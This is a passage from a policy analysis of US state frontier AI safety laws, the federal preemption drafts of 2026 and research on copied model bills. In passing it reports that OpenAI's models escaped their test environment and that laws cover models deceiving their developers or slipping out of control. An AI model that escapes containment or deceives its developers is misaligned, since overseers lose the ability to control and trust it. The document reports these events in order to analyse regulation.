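ALEC supports federalism, which favors letting states decide, but it also supports limited government and free markets, which favor a ban on state AI regulation. Its model policies depend on states being able to legislate, though the 2025 moratorium would not have blocked all of them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the moratorium made an exception for state laws "facilitating" AI. ALEC's Right to Compute Act would probably have survived because it restrains government, while a rule on mental health chatbots like the one ALEC adopted a year later would probably have been blocked.

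Republican legislators, who make up most of ALEC's membership, have disagreed with Trump about preemption. Besides the 130 who signed a letter in 2025, 98 signed another in June 2026. The letters do not list which signers belong to ALEC, so they cannot show how divided its membership is. Neither Daniel Zolnikov nor Keith Ammon, the sponsors of the right-to-compute bills in Montana and New Hampshire, signed the 2026 letter. This is weak evidence of their views, since most legislators who oppose preemption did not sign.

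### State text reaches Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing", according to LawAI, a legal research group. The new draft proposes federal rules for frontier models.

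Those rules came largely from the states. The draft uses SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds and its requirements to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. The table compares some of the draft's other provisions, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes them, with the three state laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | June 2026 federal draft |
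|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Within a year of enactment, then every six months |
| Who may audit | – | – | Auditors meeting the act's criteria | Organizations with a federal license |
| Loss of control that hurts nobody | No report | No report | No report | Report |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
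| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |
| Laws it overrides | New local rules | None | Local rules | State laws specifically regulating model development, for three years |

The biggest addition in the federal draft is its audits. Illinois's auditors check only compliance, but the federal draft's auditors, called independent verification organizations, would also assess whether a company is doing enough to reduce catastrophic risk. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass an Illinois audit but fail a federal one. The federal government would license the auditors, which partly answers TechNet's objection in Illinois that private auditors would have no national standards. It could also order extra audits after a serious incident.

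The draft is weaker than the state laws in a few places. It leaves out one of the four kinds of incident that SB 53 covers, a model deceiving its own developer. It also exempts any developer with $50 million or less in revenue, so a startup that trained a frontier model before selling anything would have no obligations, not even the transparency and incident reports that California requires.

The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft's fines may also be less strict than the states', because the draft seems to cap fines for a continuing violation at $1 million a day, while the state laws have no clear daily cap. The cap could matter if a company broke many rules at once. But the draft looks much tougher on a single continuing violation. A company that failed to publish a framework for 100 days could be fined $100 million under the draft, while California might count the failure as one violation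 and seek $1 million.

### What three years of preemption would cover

The draft would stop states from passing or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI and how companies offer it to the public. Trahan said the draft would reshape states' power without removing it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

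An explanatory document from her office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules, but state legislators could not change them. The same document said the draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

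Development and use are often hard to separate. A state could probably still require a chatbot to tell users that it is not human. But if the state required a company to train its model not to encourage self-harm, the company could argue that the law regulates development.

On June 16, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress against the draft. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, and ARI helped organize and write the letter, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Sen. Michael Moore, 2026). StateScoop counted 51 signers who had also signed the 2025 letter, so three-quarters were new. This suggests that ARI recruited widely each time rather than just calling on a standing group.

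The list, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), includes people from most of the channels. Maroney, Hester and Colorado's Robert Rodriguez came from the multistate working group. Paul Cutler of Utah had co-chaired the NCSL committee that handles AI. Four sponsors of frontier bills signed: Edly-Allen of Illinois, Doug Fiefia of Utah, and Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York.

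Yet the letter never mentions frontier models or catastrophic risk. It discusses chatbots, artists' rights, data centers, discrimination and privacy, subjects that can unite legislators who would disagree about SB 53. It also objects that the draft would override state laws on model development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". That is a fair objection for California's law on training data, but it is wrong about frontier safety, where the draft contained a framework stricter in several ways than any state's.

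Trahan also faced pressure in Massachusetts, where ARI ran advertisements and local groups including Common Cause wrote to her on June 17. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

### The FRONTIER Act

In late July, seven weeks after the draft, Trahan, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). OpenAI's models had just escaped their test environment, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, cited the escape in the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would probably have covered the escape, because its definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control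 even if no one is hurt.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the one below:

1. **Frontier developers**, defined much as in SB 53, publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
2. **Large frontier developers** have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They must follow and publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and undergo an annual compliance audit.
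3. **Very large frontier developers** have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. They must retain a licensed verification organization to assess continually whether their risk mitigation is good enough.

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, renewable on a fresh finding. The developer could challenge the order, and the Secretary would have to justify it. No state frontier law, including SB 53, gives officials a comparable power. The power could be slow to take effect, because an official would first have to find that a disaster was imminent.

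The sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption to state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI, and they explicitly exempted laws that protect minors. According to the summary, states may not impose "new" obligations on these subjects. The word "new" could suggest that existing laws survive, but the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause is aimed at. Whistleblower protection is not one of the three subjects, so California's might remain in force.

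However, the bill removes the three-year limit. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, pointed out that states would lose their powers immediately and permanently, while a market of licensed auditors would take years to develop. He also objected that developers would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it. The auditors' continuing assessment partly addresses this second objection, but only for very large developers and only once there are licensed auditors to hire.

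According to the summary, a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, the official could not extend the law to a company that used better training methods to build a dangerous model with a tenth of today's computation. State legislatures could not impose their own safety frameworks or audits on that company either, so Congress would have to pass another law.

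### The Senate draft and the new Congress

By September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

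The negotiators were Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. No text had been published, so nobody outside the talks could tell how broad the override of state law was.

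Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. After the November elections, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the new Congress wanted "heavy-handed" regulation but would have to get it past a president who prefers a light touch. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

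In June, Axios expected a Democratic House to work from the party's own framework, with fewer concessions on preemption, instead of Trahan's deal. But any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both chambers required to override a veto. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, likewise argues that preemption needs support from both parties. A law that lets every state add stricter rules may be as hard to pass as one that overrides the states and offers them nothing in return.

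### A ready minimum, or a modest rule with stronger ones forbidden?

The optimistic view is that common state text gives Congress a starting point. Legislators in three states had already argued over the thresholds and definitions, and large developers were complying with them, so Obernolte and Trahan could spend their effort on audits and emergency powers. The pessimistic view is that the same text lets Congress adopt rules the industry can already accept and forbid anything stronger. Carson made this argument about the June draft, saying it would turn the current floor for state AI legislation into a federal ceiling.

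SB 53 and its copies did not create the demand for federal preemption, as one version of the pessimistic view holds, because Congress first considered it in May 2025, before any state had a frontier law. The state laws may even have led supporters of preemption to offer more in return. In 2025 they offered nothing. A year later they were offering SB 53's duties plus audits, then emergency orders as well, and by September a duty of care. The state laws are only part of the explanation, because models also became more dangerous during that time and the July hack made the danger public. Still, there would have been less to bargain over if the moratorium had passed.

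Both House bills would require more outside checking than SB 53 or any other state law does, and the FRONTIER Act would also create a power to stop a release. If Congress had passed either bill in July 2026, most rules for the largest developers would have become stronger that day.

The pessimists' case is much stronger over a longer period. Suppose Congress had enacted SB 53 word for word in October 2025 and permanently barred states from going further. Illinois could not have required audits the next year, and after the Hugging Face hack only Congress could have fixed the definition of a reportable incident. Congress has yet to pass its first frontier law, while three states passed theirs within a year. The more than 130 organizations that opposed the June draft proposed an alternative in a letter quoted in Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026):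 "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." This would keep the benefits of the common text and still let states add to it, but it would remove the single national standard that companies and Obernolte want from the deal.

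## What research on copied bills predicts, and how the frontier AI bills compare

SB 53's text reached Congress after only two other states had passed laws based on it. Whether it would keep spreading without federal action depends on who copies bills and why. Political scientists and reporters have studied this for years, mostly by looking at bills on topics such as taxes, guns and lawsuits. Their work predicts that legislatures with few staff copy more text and that organizations with members in many states get more bills passed. So far, the frontier AI bills fit neither prediction well.

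### Who uses ALEC's bills

A leaked internal ALEC scorecard from 1995 lists 231 state laws based on the group's model bills. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) compares the totals for 49 states with a 1995 survey of state legislators. States passed more ALEC bills when their legislators were more conservative, had less money for staff and research, and spent less of their time on policy. The median state passed three. The paper's statistical model predicts about 14 in the state whose legislators spent the least time on policy, and about two where they spent the most.

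He also traced ALEC bills to their sponsors in ten states. Just over half of the 1,236 legislators he studied had written or sponsored at least one. Legislators with no committee leadership post took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those with three or more posts, who usually have better access to staff. Ideology made a bigger difference, with the predicted share 22 percentage points higher for the most conservative legislator than for the most liberal. Being a Republican added only seven points.

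Hertel-Fernandez argues that scarce resources matter most for legislators who already agree with ALEC. In the most conservative state, his model predicts 11 more ALEC laws from the least professional legislature than from the most professional one. In the most liberal state, the gap is only three, which could be due to chance. The evidence for his argument is weaker than these predictions suggest, because the term that tests whether the effect of resources depends on ideology is close to zero in the state model and not significant in either model. The state model estimates percentage changes, so the same percentage cut removes more laws from a state that had many to begin with.

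He acknowledges other limits. The scorecard covers one year, ALEC wrote it, and no group on the left was similar enough to compare. ALEC also chose which states and issues to concentrate on, and he could not measure that. But he checked the list against laws in the ten states and matched nearly all of them.

Illinois complicates the staffing explanation. Its legislature was fairly professional, yet its members introduced 52 ALEC bills in 1995, the most of any state, and passed 11. Republicans controlled both chambers and the governorship that year. California legislators introduced 41 but passed very few.

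### Ten thousand copies

In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a much larger count. Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills and used software to compare them with nearly a million bills introduced between 2010 and October 2018. The software scored each pair out of 100, based on the number and length of the word strings they shared. At least 10,000 bills scored 80 or more, and over 2,100 of those became law.

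About 1% of bills were close copies, and about a fifth of the copies passed. The reporters did not compare this with how often other bills pass, so the figure does not show that copying helps a bill pass. The true number of copies is certainly higher. According to the Center for Public Integrity's account of the method, about 10,000 more bills scored below 80 but were probably copies too. Many groups also keep their model bills private, and the software cannot detect ideas that legislators have reworded.

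Mississippi had more copied bills than any other state, according to *Investigation finds special interests wrote at least 10,000 bills* (2019). Its legislature is part-time and conservative, so this finding fits both of Hertel-Fernandez's explanations and does not distinguish between them.

Reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and half knew they had used a model bill. Twenty said they did not know the source or had written at least part of the bill themselves. Five insisted the bill was their own work, although several passages matched a model bill almost word for word. Pennsylvania's Thomas Murt had sponsored or co-sponsored 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator, but was the main sponsor of only one. His colleagues had recruited him with short memos that left out the bills' text and who had written it.

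The Goldwater Institute, a conservative group in Arizona that is not a membership organization, promoted the most successful copied bill, a "Right to Try" act letting terminally ill patients use experimental drugs. It passed in 41 states, and Congress adopted a version in 2018. Goldwater planned to win enough states to put pressure on Congress. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" has a similar logic, except that OpenAI hopes the state laws can serve as a national standard by themselves.

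### Staffing and copied wording

In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2018), Hansen, Jansa and Gray studied how much text states borrow from each other. They collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, such as "stand your ground" laws on self-defense. They matched each state's law with the most similar law from a state that had acted earlier. They scored similarity by comparing how often each word appears in two texts, a common method for detecting plagiarism. A score of 100 means the word frequencies match exactly.

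More professional legislatures copied less. The predicted score was about 21 points lower for California, which has the most professional legislature, than for New Hampshire, which has the least. A second index of professionalism gave a gap of 14 points. Scores were about nine points higher when an interest group had written a model bill on the subject. Spending on staff seemed to be the main reason legislatures differed, but this result, which the researchers call suggestive, was no longer statistically significant when they relaxed some of the model's assumptions.

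A bill can score high and still contain an important change. Oklahoma's "stand your ground" law scored 88 against Florida's, but Oklahoma had extended the protection to people at work.

In *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures*, Hansen and Jansa (2021) looked at 18 policies and again found that legislatures with more resources rewrote more on average. But legislatures with few resources rewrote complex policies about as much as the others did. A frontier law, with its computing thresholds and ten-part safety frameworks, is surely complex, so staffing may matter less for it than for simpler laws.

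Garrett and Jansa had earlier asked whether states copy each other or copy interest groups. On the two issues they studied, legislators tended to start from a group's model bill rather than another state's law, according to a 2015 summary on an LSE blog. The distinction is less clear for SB 53, because a legislator who copies it is copying another state's statute, which itself came from three advocacy groups.

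Copying may also make laws less effective. Jansa told Route Fifty (2022) that more heavily copied laws, on subjects including vaping, bullying and organ donation, were about 12% less successful. Nobody can run the same test on frontier AI laws, because the catastrophes they are meant to prevent are too rare to measure.

### What studies of AI bills have found

The largest text comparison of AI bills, by Pham and colleagues, found little copying from model bills. The researchers compared 1,804 bills with three model bills: Workday's, ALEC's proposal for a state AI office, and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group. At most 25 were highly similar to any of the three. Twelve matched the Lawyers' Committee's text, and five of those were in Congress.

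Only four bills matched ALEC's model, one each in Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah. A similarity score doesn't show which text came first. The Utah bill may be the original, because ALEC finalized its model in August 2024 and gives Utah's 2024 law as its example.

The researchers also cut 245 long bills down to the passages around their AI keywords, so they may have missed some copying. More importantly, their data end in April 2025, before California passed SB 53 or ALEC adopted its Right to Compute Act, so the data cannot show whether states copied either one.

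*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference summary covering more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025, reports that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions, while repetition within a state was common. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a Georgia Tech study, also found limited reuse of text from other states and earlier sessions. The dispute over "controlling factor" showed that even one borrowed definition can matter.

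Counting AI bills also exaggerates how much regulation states are considering. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) classified the bills in NCSL's database and found that one in four was purely procedural, setting up a task force or asking for a report.

Frontier bills are very different from this general pattern. MultiState counts only a handful of them each session, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three as an apparently coordinated set. CSIS notes that key state legislators worked together and that many of the same advocacy groups and companies took part in several states, which is better evidence of coordination than the shared text.

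### The frontier bills of 2025 and 2026

The table compares the main frontier bills with SB 53 as signed. The last column gives their status in early December 2026. Massachusetts and Michigan count as "not law" because neither is on AEI's October 2026 list of states with frontier laws.

| Bill | Channel | Main departures from SB 53 | Direction | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | AI safety groups, with Anthropic's support | – | Baseline | Law, September 2025 |
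| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Governor's copy of SB 53, after a trade group asked for matching rules | 72-hour incident reports, new oversight office, higher repeat fines; no whistleblower protection | Mostly stronger | Law, December 2025; amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | AI safety groups and AI companies | Annual audit, higher repeat fines, registration and oversight fees | Stronger | Law, July 2026 |
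| Illinois SB 3261 | Probably AI safety groups, judging by shared text | Annual audit, ban on releases posing unreasonable risk, child protection plan | Stronger | Sponsor turned to SB 315 |
| Illinois SB 3312 and HB 4799 | Unknown | Exempt incident information from public records requests | About the same | Illinois passed SB 315 instead |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | Copy of California's text | None of substance | Same | Not law |
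| Michigan HB 4668 | Unknown; resembles New York's June 2025 bill | Annual audit, thresholds based on spending; no compulsory incident reports | Mixed | Not law |
| Utah HB 286 | AI safety groups | Child protection plan, more incidents to report, higher repeat fines | Mostly stronger | Failed after White House opposition |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | AI safety groups | Child protection plan, more incidents to report, definitions the Attorney General can update | Stronger | Committee replaced the text; the bill then failed |
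| Tennessee HB 1898 | AI safety groups | Child protection plan, more incidents to report, higher repeat fines | Stronger | House removed the frontier provisions; Senate did not act |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Senator Maroney, with the governor and attorney general | Mainly whistleblower protection | Weaker | Law, May 2026 |

Massachusetts's S 2630 is the simplest case. It has the same thresholds and reporting deadlines as California's SB 53, leaves outside evaluation optional, and would adopt SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident. Like any copy of SB 53, it would mainly add another state's officials to enforce the same duties. The evaluator requirement that Anthropic supports in Massachusetts is in a separate bond bill.

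Michigan's HB 4668 is harder to classify. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced it in late June 2025, soon after New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe it as closer to that act than to SB 53, with an auditor added. Their description is right about which developers the bill covers. The bill applies to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training, including at least $5 million on a single model, so, like the original RAISE Act, it could put the full duties on a startup with little revenue. CSIS thinks the $5 million figure was aimed at cheap but capable models like DeepSeek's R1.

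But HB 4668 leaves out two of the RAISE Act's strongest parts. As Phillips-Robins and Singer explain, it does not ban risky releases or require incident reports. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed the law and its own safety protocol, but the state might never hear about a dangerous incident between audits.

The timing suggests that Lightner's draft of the Michigan bill borrowed from New York's bill, but CSIS mentions an Illinois bill, HB 3506, with the same $100 million test. Either bill could have been the source, or all three could have used an earlier draft. In June 2026 CSIS judged that Michigan's bill was not close to final approval. It and S 2630 will lapse when new legislatures meet in January 2027, unless legislators pass them first.

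CSIS concludes that the strictest approaches to frontier regulation have failed while more moderate ones have become law. This is true of SB 1047, New York's original bill and SB 3261, but it does not explain the other outcomes in the table. Illinois passed a law that requires audits, while Massachusetts has not passed an exact copy of SB 53, and three Republican-led states rejected bills that did not require them.

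Right-to-compute bills have a similar record. In April 2026, Montana's SB 212, which came from a state senator and a local think tank, was still the only such law in force. New Hampshire's HB 1124, based on ALEC's model, stalled in the Senate. Ohio's H.B. 392 and South Carolina's H. 4657, which are closer to Montana's text, were pending then. All four count as weaker on limits to later regulation.

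### Staffing, party control or federal pressure?

Eight states considered a full frontier bill, not counting Connecticut's narrower law. NCSL classes the legislatures of California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan as roughly full-time, puts Nebraska's and Tennessee's in a middle group, and classes Utah's as part-time. All three laws came from full-time legislatures.

Hansen and colleagues measured how much a state copied once it had passed a law. They did not use staffing to predict which states would pass one, so the wording of the frontier AI bills is a fairer test of their research. It predicts that better-staffed legislatures copy less, but the bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, which have some of the best-staffed legislatures in the country, closely match SB 53. Governor Hochul's draft for New York was almost word for word the same, as was most of the text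 of Illinois's SB 315 and the Massachusetts bill.

New York and Illinois probably copied California's definitions because companies wanted matching laws and reusing the definitions avoided a new fight over each one. Staffing probably had little to do with it. Legislators and their staff then worked on the additions, such as New York's oversight office and Illinois's audit. Those additions would barely affect a plagiarism score, though they matter more than the shared text.

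Party control predicts which bills passed slightly better than staffing does. Democrats control the legislature and the governorship in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and three of those four states passed frontier laws, while none of the other four states did. Three of the five states with full-time legislatures passed one. The two measures differ only on Michigan, which has a full-time legislature but divided government. Connecticut slightly strengthens the case for party control, since Democrats there passed a partial law with a legislature in NCSL's middle group.

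National studies have the same problem. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states lead on AI bills in general. A follow-up from Brookings, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, suggests that less active Republican states may oppose regulation or lack the capacity for it. Any test would have to separate these two explanations.

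Party control is far from decisive, though. SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52–5, and Democrats hold 40 of the 59 seats, so at least 12 Republicans voted for it. A Republican wrote Michigan's bill, which requires an audit. Many states with Democratic majorities are not in the table.

Federal pressure explains fewer cases. It is the most likely reason the bill failed in Utah, where the White House called it unfixable, and it may have contributed in Tennessee. There is no public sign of it in Nebraska, where the committee preferred a different chatbot bill. Illinois passed its law despite Trump's executive order. Pressure from a Republican White House also works mainly on Republicans, so it is partly why party matters, and it is hard to separate the two explanations.

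The failures in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee may not need a special explanation, because most model bills fail. ALEC claimed that states introduced 826 bills based on its models in 2009 and passed 115, about one in seven. If each of the three frontier bills had a one-in-seven chance of passing, independently of the others, all three would fail 63% of the time. Three laws from eight states is a high rate by comparison, although ALEC's figure counts bills rather than states.

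The prediction about membership organizations fits the AI bills less well. Despite ALEC's large membership, its right-to-compute text had not become law anywhere by April 2026, and NCSL does not write AI bills. Encode and the Secure AI Project have no legislators as members, yet they were sources of SB 53, and the Secure AI Project helped amend SB 315. It is too early to call ALEC's model bill a failure, since most legislatures have had only one session to consider it.

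Membership may still give an organization lasting relationships with legislators, which drafts and lobbyists cannot provide. Hertel-Fernandez told the reporters behind the 2019 count that ALEC starts building these relationships when legislators are first elected. The safety groups had much less time to do this in Nebraska and Tennessee. When legislators there had to choose which half of a bill to keep, they kept the child safety half, which had the support of parents' and religious groups with local members.

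Hertel-Fernandez's theory suggests that legislators are most likely to copy a model AI bill when they have few staff and already want to regulate AI, but nobody has yet tried a legislature like that. Rhode Island and New Mexico may fit, since both have part-time legislatures with Democratic majorities. Outside the large Democratic states, the safety groups' best-known drafts went to Republican-led states, where legislators had fewer staff but their support for regulating AI was less certain.

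### Private drafts and bills nobody introduced

Eight states are too few to separate the effect of staffing from that of party. If Massachusetts passed S 2630 this month, all four Democratic-led states and four of the five full-time legislatures would have passed a frontier bill. If Michigan passed HB 4668 instead, staffing would become the better predictor. No statistical method can separate the two effects here, because the large full-time legislatures that took up frontier bills are mostly Democratic.

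The "channel" column also depends on what the public record contains. In Nebraska, a lobbyist told a committee that he had helped to develop the bill. Michigan has no comparable statement about HB 4668, which could have come from an advocacy group, a company or Lightner's own reading of New York's text. Sponsors' accounts would help, but they would need checking against drafts and e-mails, because the 2019 interviews suggest that some sponsors do not know where their text came from.

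Organizations also choose which states to try. If Encode and the Secure AI Project picked the most promising Republican-led states, a bill's chances in the others are probably even lower than the three failures suggest. They may instead have picked states that would make frontier regulation look bipartisan, in which case some of the untried states could be easier.

The largest gap is the states with no frontier bill. Nearly every state whose legislature met in 2026 considered some AI legislation, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), but few considered rules for frontier developers. Some legislators may have had no interest. Others may have feared losing federal broadband money, or heard from a company or party leader that a bill would fail. Where drafting offices' records of abandoned requests are public, they could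 help distinguish these reasons, but they would not include legislators who gave up before requesting a draft.
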